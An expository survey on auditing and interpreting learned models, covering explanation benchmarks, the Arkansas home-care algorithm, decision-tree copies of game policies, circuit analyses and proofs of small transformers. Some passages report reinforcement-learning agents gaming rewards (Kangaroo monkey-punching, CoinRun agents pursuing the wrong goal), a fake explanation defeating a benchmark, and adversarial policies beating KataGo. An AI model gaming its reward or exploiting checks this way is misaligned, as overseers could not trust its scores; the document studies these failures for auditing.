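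The studied models were wrong on half of the inputs, so a subject that always gave the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, a subject must also match at least 40% of the errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same inputs mislead both the subject and the studied model. Adding explanations usually raised scores only a little, and it lowered them for one of the four language models.

The content of the explanations often made little difference either. In a task about professional biographies, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on average when the choice was between dentist, physician and surgeon.

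To guard against this shortcut, ConSim replaces the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues defeated this safeguard with a fake explanation that only revealed the name behind each label. The fake contained no information about how the studied model made its decisions, but it scored higher than every real method they tested. They recommend including such a fake in every comparison, using several language models as subjects, and testing on more of the inputs that the studied model gets wrong.

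The language models probably solved the problem themselves and ignored the policy, as a good noughts-and-crosses player might when given a vague rule. They may sometimes have used the explanations, which helped more on a dataset where the answers were hard to tell apart. But a language model that is good at the task can score well without learning anything about the model it is supposed to predict.

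### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Slack and colleagues justified their two tasks with the example of a defense attorney who may want to check the calculation behind a client's risk score and then argue about how a small change in the facts would alter it. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018, The Verge) describes a lawyer in Arkansas who tried something very similar in a dispute over home care.

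In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Until then, assessors had used their own judgment. The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages. It uses about 60 items from an assessment and a kind of flowchart to sort each person into a category, which determines the hours. On a few items, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved.

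Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state on behalf of two people, including an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, a professor who had helped develop the algorithm, whether he could take a person's assessment and sort it into a category. Fries said he could and looked over Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation and promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

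The state missed the fault in routine use, and it came to light when a lawyer asked for the calculation behind one person's result. Lecher doesn't report who spotted the error or whether Fries finished sorting the assessment, so the case doesn't clearly prove that a hand run found the fault.

The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was an error, but said of the diabetes omission that "as far as we knew, we were doing it the right way." Fries reported that the omission had hurt about 19% of the people in the program, but he wouldn't call it an error. He described the choice between the two versions as a "very, very marginal call" and thought it would not be unreasonable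 for Arkansas to keep the one without diabetes, as New York had done.

Anyone recalculating Jacobs's hours therefore needed to know which version the state was supposed to use. A perfect hand calculation with the installed version would have reproduced the cut and made it seem correct. An automated evaluation had the same weakness but could have been much faster. A program that compared the installed software with the intended version on past assessments would probably have exposed both faults before anyone's hours were cut.

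The people affected could not do either check. De Liban told the court that the state had published no standards for the system, and that finding the error had taken hundreds of hours. At one point, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, most on procedural grounds. In May 2018 a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for its use, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

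After an earlier ruling in the federal case, the state began giving people lists of the assessment items that had changed since the previous year. But a person still needs the 20 pages of rules to work out which of those changes reduced their hours.

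## Tracing policies that play games, 2018–2026

Anyone with enough patience could recalculate a person's hours from the 20 printed pages of the Arkansas algorithm. A neural network that has learned a policy by playing a game millions of times has no such pages, and its weights aren't labeled the way MENACE's boxes were, one for each position. Researchers first have to turn the weights into something a person can follow, which can be worth the effort because a game policy can score well for the wrong reason.

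### A good move for the wrong reason

In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and bat a ball between them. Here is a small made-up policy for one of the paddles, written as a decision tree:

1. Is the opponent's paddle more than 4 pixels higher than this one? If so, move up.
2. If not, is it more than 4 pixels lower? If so, move down.
3. Otherwise, stay.

Suppose the policy's paddle is at height 60, the opponent's is at 80 and the ball is at 78. The opponent's paddle is 20 pixels higher, so the answer to the first question is yes and the policy's paddle moves up. This is the right move because the ball is higher too. Neither question involves the ball, but the opponent's paddle follows it, so the policy will nearly always move the right way. If the opponent's paddle got stuck at 40 with the ball at 78, the policy would move down and miss.

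Counting points can't distinguish this policy from one that follows the ball as long as the opponent behaves normally. If the policy is in this form, a person can see the difference in seconds by tracing a single decision.

### From a network to a tree or a program

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to copy a network:

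1. The network plays some games, and the computer records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. The computer fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the computer records what the network would have done in each.
4. The computer adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new tree and goes back to step 3. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

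VIPER concentrates on situations where the choice of action matters. It weights each one by the difference between the reward the network expects and the reward it would expect after the worst available action. In Pong, these might be 10 and 9.9 when the ball is far away, and 10 and 8 just before it arrives. The differences are 0.1 and 2, so VIPER would use the second situation 20 times as often. On the Atari version of the game, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) got a perfect score. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

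*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot do the computations of deep VIPER trees by hand. That seems too pessimistic for a single decision, which took at most 16 questions in the 769-node tree.

Researchers can also copy a network into a short program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 copies of game and robot policies, as trees, linear formulas and small networks. They translated them into Python with every operation written out. One example plays Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

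- **Push left:** 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- **Don't push:** −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- **Push right:** −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling left at v = −0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. If the car is rolling right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. In both cases it pushes the way the car is already moving, which builds up a swing. Each decision takes six multiplications, and these two decisions are enough to suggest the strategy.

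Kohler and colleagues used the time a computer takes to make one decision, and the size of the program, as stand-ins for Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. Trees were generally faster than networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree. A tree offered the best balance of score and simplicity on Pong, while a small network did on Lunar Lander. None of the copies could solve Seaquest, which describes each situation with 180 numbers. These measurements are much easier to make than a study with people is to run. But running time probably understates how much harder formulas are than trees for a person, who takes longer to multiply 30.830 by 0.02 than to compare two numbers, while a computer does both at about the same speed.

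### How closely the copy must match

A copy of a policy may have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that played a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall, and the tree got a perfect score in test games. They then checked it with Z3, a program that can test a whole range of starting positions at once, and found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. They examined this case by hand, found where the tree was choosing a clearly bad action, and added a question to correct it. They then used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so an auditor would have been wrong to blame it.

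An audit can reliably detect a fault only if the copy and the network disagree less often than the fault occurs. Suppose they choose different actions in 50 of 1,000 situations, so they agree 95% of the time. If the copy makes a certain bad move in 80 situations, the network must make it in at least 30 of them. But if the copy makes it in only 20, all 20 could be among the 50 disagreements, and the network might never make that move. For a fault that affects 1 situation in 1,000, the copy must agree with the network more than 99.9% of the time.

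An audit that finds nothing wrong with the copy proves even less, because the network could still make bad moves in any of the 50 situations. The percentage also applies only to the kind of situation in which someone measured it. When an audit finds a fault, the simplest check is to run the network on the same situation.

High agreement between a copy and the original policy doesn't guarantee similar results either. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial game in which the best policy walks left along a corridor, then moves down at one spot to collect a reward. In a version that lasts 102 steps, a copy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy on only one step, but it misses the turn and scores 0. Another copy that always goes right disagrees on 101 steps, but it reaches a different reward and scores more than 101 out of 102.

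The choice of inputs can hide a fault. The 769-node Pong tree was a copy of a network that saw the whole screen, but the tree received information only about the ball and its own paddle, not the opponent's. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, nobody could have discovered this from the tree.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these numbers, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, these agents averaged 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player.

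The researchers traced one of the tree's decisions and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They also found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, their heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

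To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their own agents and ordinary networks trained on screen images both fell to about the level of random play. Tracing one agent had pointed to a fault in others, and testing them directly supported that finding. Hiding a paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could account for part of the drop. But when they removed the opponent from their agents' inputs and retrained them, the agents scored 17.5 on the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent, so winning doesn't require watching the opponent.

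Saliency maps, an earlier kind of evidence, had been misleading here. They highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used them to judge whether agents acted for the right reasons. Similar maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for Pong networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. Such a map can show that an object matters, but not how the network uses it.

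An automated test could have found the Pong fault with less work, if someone had thought of the right change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most make the game easier. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, for instance, all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, one of the more robust types, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games. About 130 people also tried these games after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and on average they improved on 13 of the 15.

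A collection like this would probably have exposed the problem without any tracing, since running a trained agent on a variation takes only 30 games. But one of its variations, a Pong opponent that freezes after returning the ball, was among the changes Delfosse and colleagues used to check what they had seen in the tree. A lower score also doesn't show which input the agent relied on, which the researchers needed to know to repair it.

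Changing what the test counts is enough to expose some faults. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Without extra guidance, Delfosse and colleagues' agents averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. Counting completed levels or watching one game would have exposed this.

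### Failures in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past hazards such as enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network that chooses actions and estimates its chance of finishing the level. They used attribution to divide that estimate into contributions from features in one of the network's inner layers. Overlaying these contributions on the game showed which objects raised or lowered the estimate at each step.

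The agent failed fewer than 1 level in 100, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The network has no memory, so the hidden buzzsaw no longer affected the agent's choice, and the agent drifted into it. The network's estimate of the agent's chance of success could also be wrong without causing a failure. It once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

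Because the researchers had picked these examples themselves, they also tested their understanding by editing the weights. If they had correctly identified the feature that detects buzzsaws, disabling it should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. They also disabled the feature that detects enemies moving left, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each version failed, by what it hit.

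| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature disabled | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature disabled | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The predicted failures became about 30 times as common. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose in the last row, probably because enemies can turn around. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead of editing the network, the original agent hit one in 32.2% of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the researchers had missed.

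The analysis also left open whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. The coin raised the network's estimate of success, which suggests that the coin was the goal, but in training it was always at the end of the level. Attribution on normal levels therefore could not separate the two goals. Delfosse and colleagues describe a later experiment in which other researchers separated them by moving the coin. Trained agents avoided the coin and headed for the end of the level.

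Tracing may also work worst on the policies that most need an audit. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features they could interpret:

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 62–64% | 20% |
| 100,000 | more than 99% | about 99% | 84% |

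The last column is an average over two agents and two researchers, who sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher counted 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other counted 8.75%. The difference in performance on levels not used in training is much clearer, and finding it only required running the agents on those levels.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that a network trained only by playing the game forms internal plans, and that changing those plans steers its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described how the network makes the plans.

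The network keeps its working values in 96 grids called channels, each the size of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and concluded that 59 hold parts of plans. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. A plan develops in three ways:

- **Extension:** the network's weights copy high values from square to square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two paths meet.
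- **Pruning:** a wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so that another route can develop.
- **Competition:** if two directions are active on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test this description, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the plan channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they erased 37 plan channels chosen at random, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. They also tried to make the agent choose a different move. This succeeded 86.3% of the time when they changed the box channels, but only 53.2% of the time when they changed the channels for the agent's own path, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

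The description explains a failure found in earlier tests. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards and can solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, but no larger, because its plans fade as they get longer. If each square passed on 80% of the value to the next (a made-up figure), about 11% would be left after 10 squares and 1% after 20. Making the weights 1.2 times as strong would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 44% after 20 squares. When the researchers strengthened the real weights by that factor, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25.

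Strengthening them further can backfire. In the made-up example, a factor of 1.4 would make the value grow at every square instead of fading. The paper is inconsistent about the real network. Its main text associates a factor of 1.4 with solving a 40 × 40 level, but its appendix attributes the solution to a factor of 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted one odd choice before testing it. According to their description, the network prefers whichever route connects first, and it usually chooses shorter routes only because they take less time to extend. So they planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This is good evidence for the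 description, but the odd choice is hardly a practical failure, because the researchers had to plant the routes in the network's memory to produce it.

Other behavior remains unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes makes the network switch to a worse plan, and the description doesn't predict when. Finding failures by running the network on larger boards took less work than labeling 96 channels by hand, but the labeling made a partial repair possible.

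### A Go attack that people can play

People have also replayed by hand a strategy that a program discovered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available system for the board game Go. Each attacking program played against a fixed version of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

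The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attack, which lured KataGo into letting the attacker capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. This attack won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat the attacking program, so it wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

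Human experts then learned the ring strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman systems without a computer's help. This is a very loose form of human emulation, because the experts followed the attacker's plan rather than KataGo's policy and presumably chose many of the moves themselves.

The attacking program's wins might have depended on its ability to consult KataGo's network before every move, or on exact sequences of moves that worked only against one network. A person at the board has neither advantage, so the human wins show that the weakness is broad enough to exploit with a plan someone can remember. They also make the weakness a more practical concern, since an opponent needs only to learn the trick. But they don't explain why the network misjudges the ring.

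No simple change of conditions had exposed KataGo's weakness. Its training, in which it played against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, had not removed it. The automated search that found the attacks used less than 14% as much computing, though that could still mean about 2,000 processor-days. Once the search had found the weakness, people could reproduce it with very little effort.

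The ban on early passing stopped the first attack and barely weakened KataGo. The version with the ban won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither searched ahead. The ring attack was harder to stop. Wang and colleagues reported in the 2023 conference version of their paper that the underlying weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

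## Algorithms read out of small networks, 2020–2026

People copied the ring attack on KataGo without knowing why the network misjudges the ring. To find out, someone would have to work out what its weights compute. Researchers have done this for a few much smaller networks and written each network's method as a short procedure a person can carry out. Running the procedure by hand is far quicker than working through the network's own arithmetic, but the procedure is the researchers' description and may not match the network on every input.

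### Curve detectors with hand-written weights

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. A weight in such a network means little until someone knows what the units it connects detect. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah, one of the researchers, therefore describes first understanding the units and then reading the weights between them. To understand a unit, the team looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly and generated images that activated it even more strongly. They estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units quite well.

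Some of the units respond to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these curve detectors from units that detect lines and edges. In a simplified, made-up example, a unit detects a hill-shaped arc, which has a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right. The unit has a weight of +1 for each of those lines in its proper place and −1 for a line that slopes the wrong way. The hill scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A valley, which falls, levels out and rises, scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

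To test their explanation, the researchers wrote a small program to set the weights of a new five-layer network with hundreds of units. They then showed both networks artificial curves of various radii and orientations, and the hand-written detectors responded much like the trained ones. The test is demanding because a computer can't fill gaps in the method without being told how, as the people running the Logic Theorist probably did.

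The match shows that the method is enough to detect clean curves. It is weaker evidence about what the trained units do with photographs, which contain much besides curves. Olah also describes a test on the trained network itself. The team removed a unit that detects right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add nearly all of the other pairs.

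From the weights, the researchers worked out that the network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds by rotating. The same method works with 7 in place of 113, which makes it short enough to run by hand. To find 3 + 5 modulo 7:

1. Divide the circle into 7 steps of 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4°. The number 3 is at angle A = 154.3°, and 5 is at angle B = 257.1°.
2. Look up the cosines and sines. For A they are −0.901 and 0.434, and for B they are −0.223 and −0.975.
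3. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78
4. Score each possible answer, at angle C, with cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.
5. Choose the answer with the highest score.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
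| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The method chooses 1, which is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Even this short run reveals a misprint in the paper's first description of the method, where the first formula in step 3 has cos A cos A instead of cos A cos B. The misprinted formula gives 1.23, which is impossible because a cosine cannot be larger than 1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighboring answers are so close together that the best wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from several frequencies, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, the angle goes around the circle 14 times as the number rises from 0 to 113. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the best wrong one only 2.59, because a wrong answer that scores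 close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at others.

One run of the full network by hand takes about 277,000 multiplications, or 32 days of nonstop work at ten seconds each. The method with five frequencies takes about 1,150, or a little over three hours with a table of sines and cosines. Someone who only wants the network's answer can add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but that doesn't show how the network got there.

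### Checking the method by ablation

Ablation means switching off or freezing part of a network, as Hilton and colleagues did with the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature. Nanda and colleagues' explanation implied that removing any of the five frequencies would hurt the network's performance and that removing the others would not, and both turned out to be true.

They also tested the network's 512-unit hidden layer. According to their explanation, only ten combinations of these units matter, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of five frequencies. The table shows the effect on the loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73.

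| What the researchers kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten combinations | 5.27 |

This is strong evidence that the network depends on the method. But the loss fell by half when Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten combinations, so the parts they removed had slightly hurt the network's performance. The description omits those parts, so running it by hand would miss any mistakes they cause. A single-frequency formula fit 433 of the 512 units well and the other 79 less well.

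Other kinds of network can learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding it in a diffusion model that does modular addition with images of numbers.

### Carries that the method drops

Quirke and Barez (2023) had a chance to predict a failure when they studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers, in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. People start with the units and carry to the left, but this network writes the highest digit first, so before it writes the digits to the right, it has to work out whether they will produce a carry.

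Quirke and Barez wrote the network's method as pseudocode, a program in a form meant for people to read. For each digit of the answer:

1. Add the two digits in that column.
2. If the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, add 1.
3. If that column adds up to exactly 9 and the one to its right adds up to 10 or more, add 1.
4. Keep only the last digit of the result.

The pseudocode stops at the highest column of the two numbers, so a person has to put a zero in front of each number to get the answer's extra digit. For 45 + 55, it gives the correct answer. The tens add up to 9 and the units to 10, so step 3 puts a 1 in the hundreds column. For 445 + 555, the carry has further to go:

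| Column | Sum of the two digits | Carry found | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 (step 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 (step 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |

Finding the carry into the thousands requires checking three columns to the right, but the method checks only two, so it gives 0 instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez found that the real network also had a high loss on sums like this one, as their analysis had predicted.

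The network's low overall loss hid the problem. In one of the paper's tables, sums that involve a 9 passing on a carry even have a lower average loss than sums with no carries. Quirke and Barez warn that these averages are not very informative, because the kinds of sum differ so much in frequency.

Still, an automated evaluation would have found the failure easily. In a random sum, a column has a 10% chance of adding up to 9 and a 45% chance of adding up to 10 or more. The pseudocode fails when two columns that each add up to 9 are directly to the left of a column that carries. This pattern fits in three places in a five-column sum, so it occurs in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 1.35% of random sums. Testing 221 random sums would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running the pseudocode by hand also shows why it fails, which makes it possible to write as many failing sums as needed.

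The prediction also came only partly from the weights. Quirke and Barez began by listing the subtasks that any method of addition has to perform, and long carries were the hardest. A tester who knows arithmetic could think of long carries too. Papailiopoulos, who runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, tests every entry on 10,000 random sums and ten special cases, including the longest chains of carries.

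Ablating one attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, which supports the claim that this head adds the digits in a column. Ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. But Quirke and Barez did not test their account of how the network combines the heads' results, or work out the details of the slightly different method the network uses for the first two digits of the answer.

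A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a method that can handle longer chains of carries. It sorts each column into three groups: certain to carry, certain not to carry, and undecided because the digits add up to 9. In 555 + 448, the units are certain to carry, so the tens carry too, and then the hundreds. The method can then correctly give 1 as the first digit of the answer, 1,003.

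### When a simplified version diverges

A short description of a network, like the decision trees copied from game networks, may match the network only on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how serious this problem is in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening bracket, which is the most recent one at the same depth.

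A simplified version that recorded only whether a depth is odd or even would never fail on strings nested at most two deep, because odd would always mean 1 and even would always mean 2. To close the curly bracket in {( )}, for example, it would look for the last opening bracket at an odd depth and find the curly one, at depth 1. In {([ ])}, however, the last opening bracket at an odd depth is the square one, at depth 3, so it would choose the square bracket when it should close the curly one. Anyone who tested it only on shallow strings would think it matched the network exactly.

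The researchers saw a similar pattern in their trained networks. They used standard methods to compress the numbers that determine the network's attention. When they kept only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. An auditor who ran the simplified version would have reported failures that the network didn't have.

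Another simplification, however, made the network attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. It would therefore have hidden some of the original network's failures.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. On these predictions, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, so the problem doesn't arise with every kind of new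 input.

Later researchers found networks that do modular addition by quite different methods from the one Nanda and colleagues described. A correct description of one network may therefore not fit another trained on the same task.

### Testing each claimed step

One reply to this objection is to test the steps of an explanation inside the network, instead of comparing only final answers. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* does this by swapping internal values between inputs. An explanation implies that some swaps should make no difference, and the researcher checks whether they do.

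A researcher can test the claim that one group of units in the modulo-7 network carries only the cosine of the total angle and another group only the sine. The sums 3 + 5 and 0 + 1 have the same total modulo 7, so the researcher takes the cosine group's values from one sum and the sine group's values from the other. If the claim is right, the network will still output 1. If the groups also carry something else that matters, such as the two separate numbers, the output may well change. Redwood Research used the method on a small language model and on a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

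Small errors can add up even if each step passes its own test, as they do in a long hand calculation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, therefore ask for two kinds of check. The first tests each described step on the network's own values. The second runs the description from the beginning, letting errors build up, and compares it with the network at every stage. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues presented only the first kind of evidence.

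Palumbo and colleagues applied both to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(x or y) and (y or not z)" is true whenever y is true. The formulas had ten such clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. According to the researchers, its first layer reads the clauses and its second tries different combinations of true and false for the variables. Five variables allow 32 combinations.

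These checks take little compute, since a computer only has to count disagreements on a set of test inputs. But they only partly answer Friedman and colleagues, because a step can pass on every test input and still fail on a kind of input missing from the test set.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy whatever they attend to. Given 3, 5, 20 and 21, a network gives 21 about 77% of its attention and 20 almost all of the rest, so 21 gets the highest score.

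The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the network works lets a proof skip many of them. For example, suppose the right answer beats a rival by 6 points when the leftover attention goes to the number 5, and by 2 points when it goes to 20. If the attention is split between 5 and 20, the lead must be between 2 and 6, so the proof can skip that case. With this reasoning, a proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

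More aggressive shortcuts replace parts of the network with simple approximations. The proof then has to assume the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out. The table shows average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
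| Also use the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for estimating sums more closely | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The guarantees also measure how good an explanation is. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got higher guarantees for networks that matched the simple description more closely.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. Suppose ten parts of a network can each shift a score by up to 1 point in either direction. In practice, the shifts mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10 points, so a lead of 5 points guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated several grids of weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

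For this task, a proof covers every input, so it answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs. But a network can meet a guarantee of average accuracy and still always fail on one kind of input. An adding network that got every sum with a long chain of carries wrong would fail on 1.35% of five-digit sums, well within the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows. The networks in the experiment could also be run on every input, which gave their exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no new kinds of insight. The method would be more useful for a network with too many inputs to run, but the unexplained errors would then have more layers in which to build up.

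### A network that almost always outputs 0

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle network that takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost any input, so ordinary testing was nearly useless. The firm gave solvers all the weights and asked what the network did.

Nobody had trained it. The weights were whole numbers that the puzzle's designers had chosen so that the network would calculate MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 16-byte number called a hash. The last two layers compare this hash with a fixed one and output 1 only if all 16 bytes match. For a byte v and its target x, they calculate:

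ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is 3 too high, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and if v is 2 too low, all three terms are 0. The last unit adds up the results for the 16 bytes and subtracts 15, so a single wrong byte makes the output 0. If hashes are spread evenly, a random text has about 1 chance in 2¹²⁸ of producing a 1, so any realistic number of random tests would almost certainly produce only 0s.

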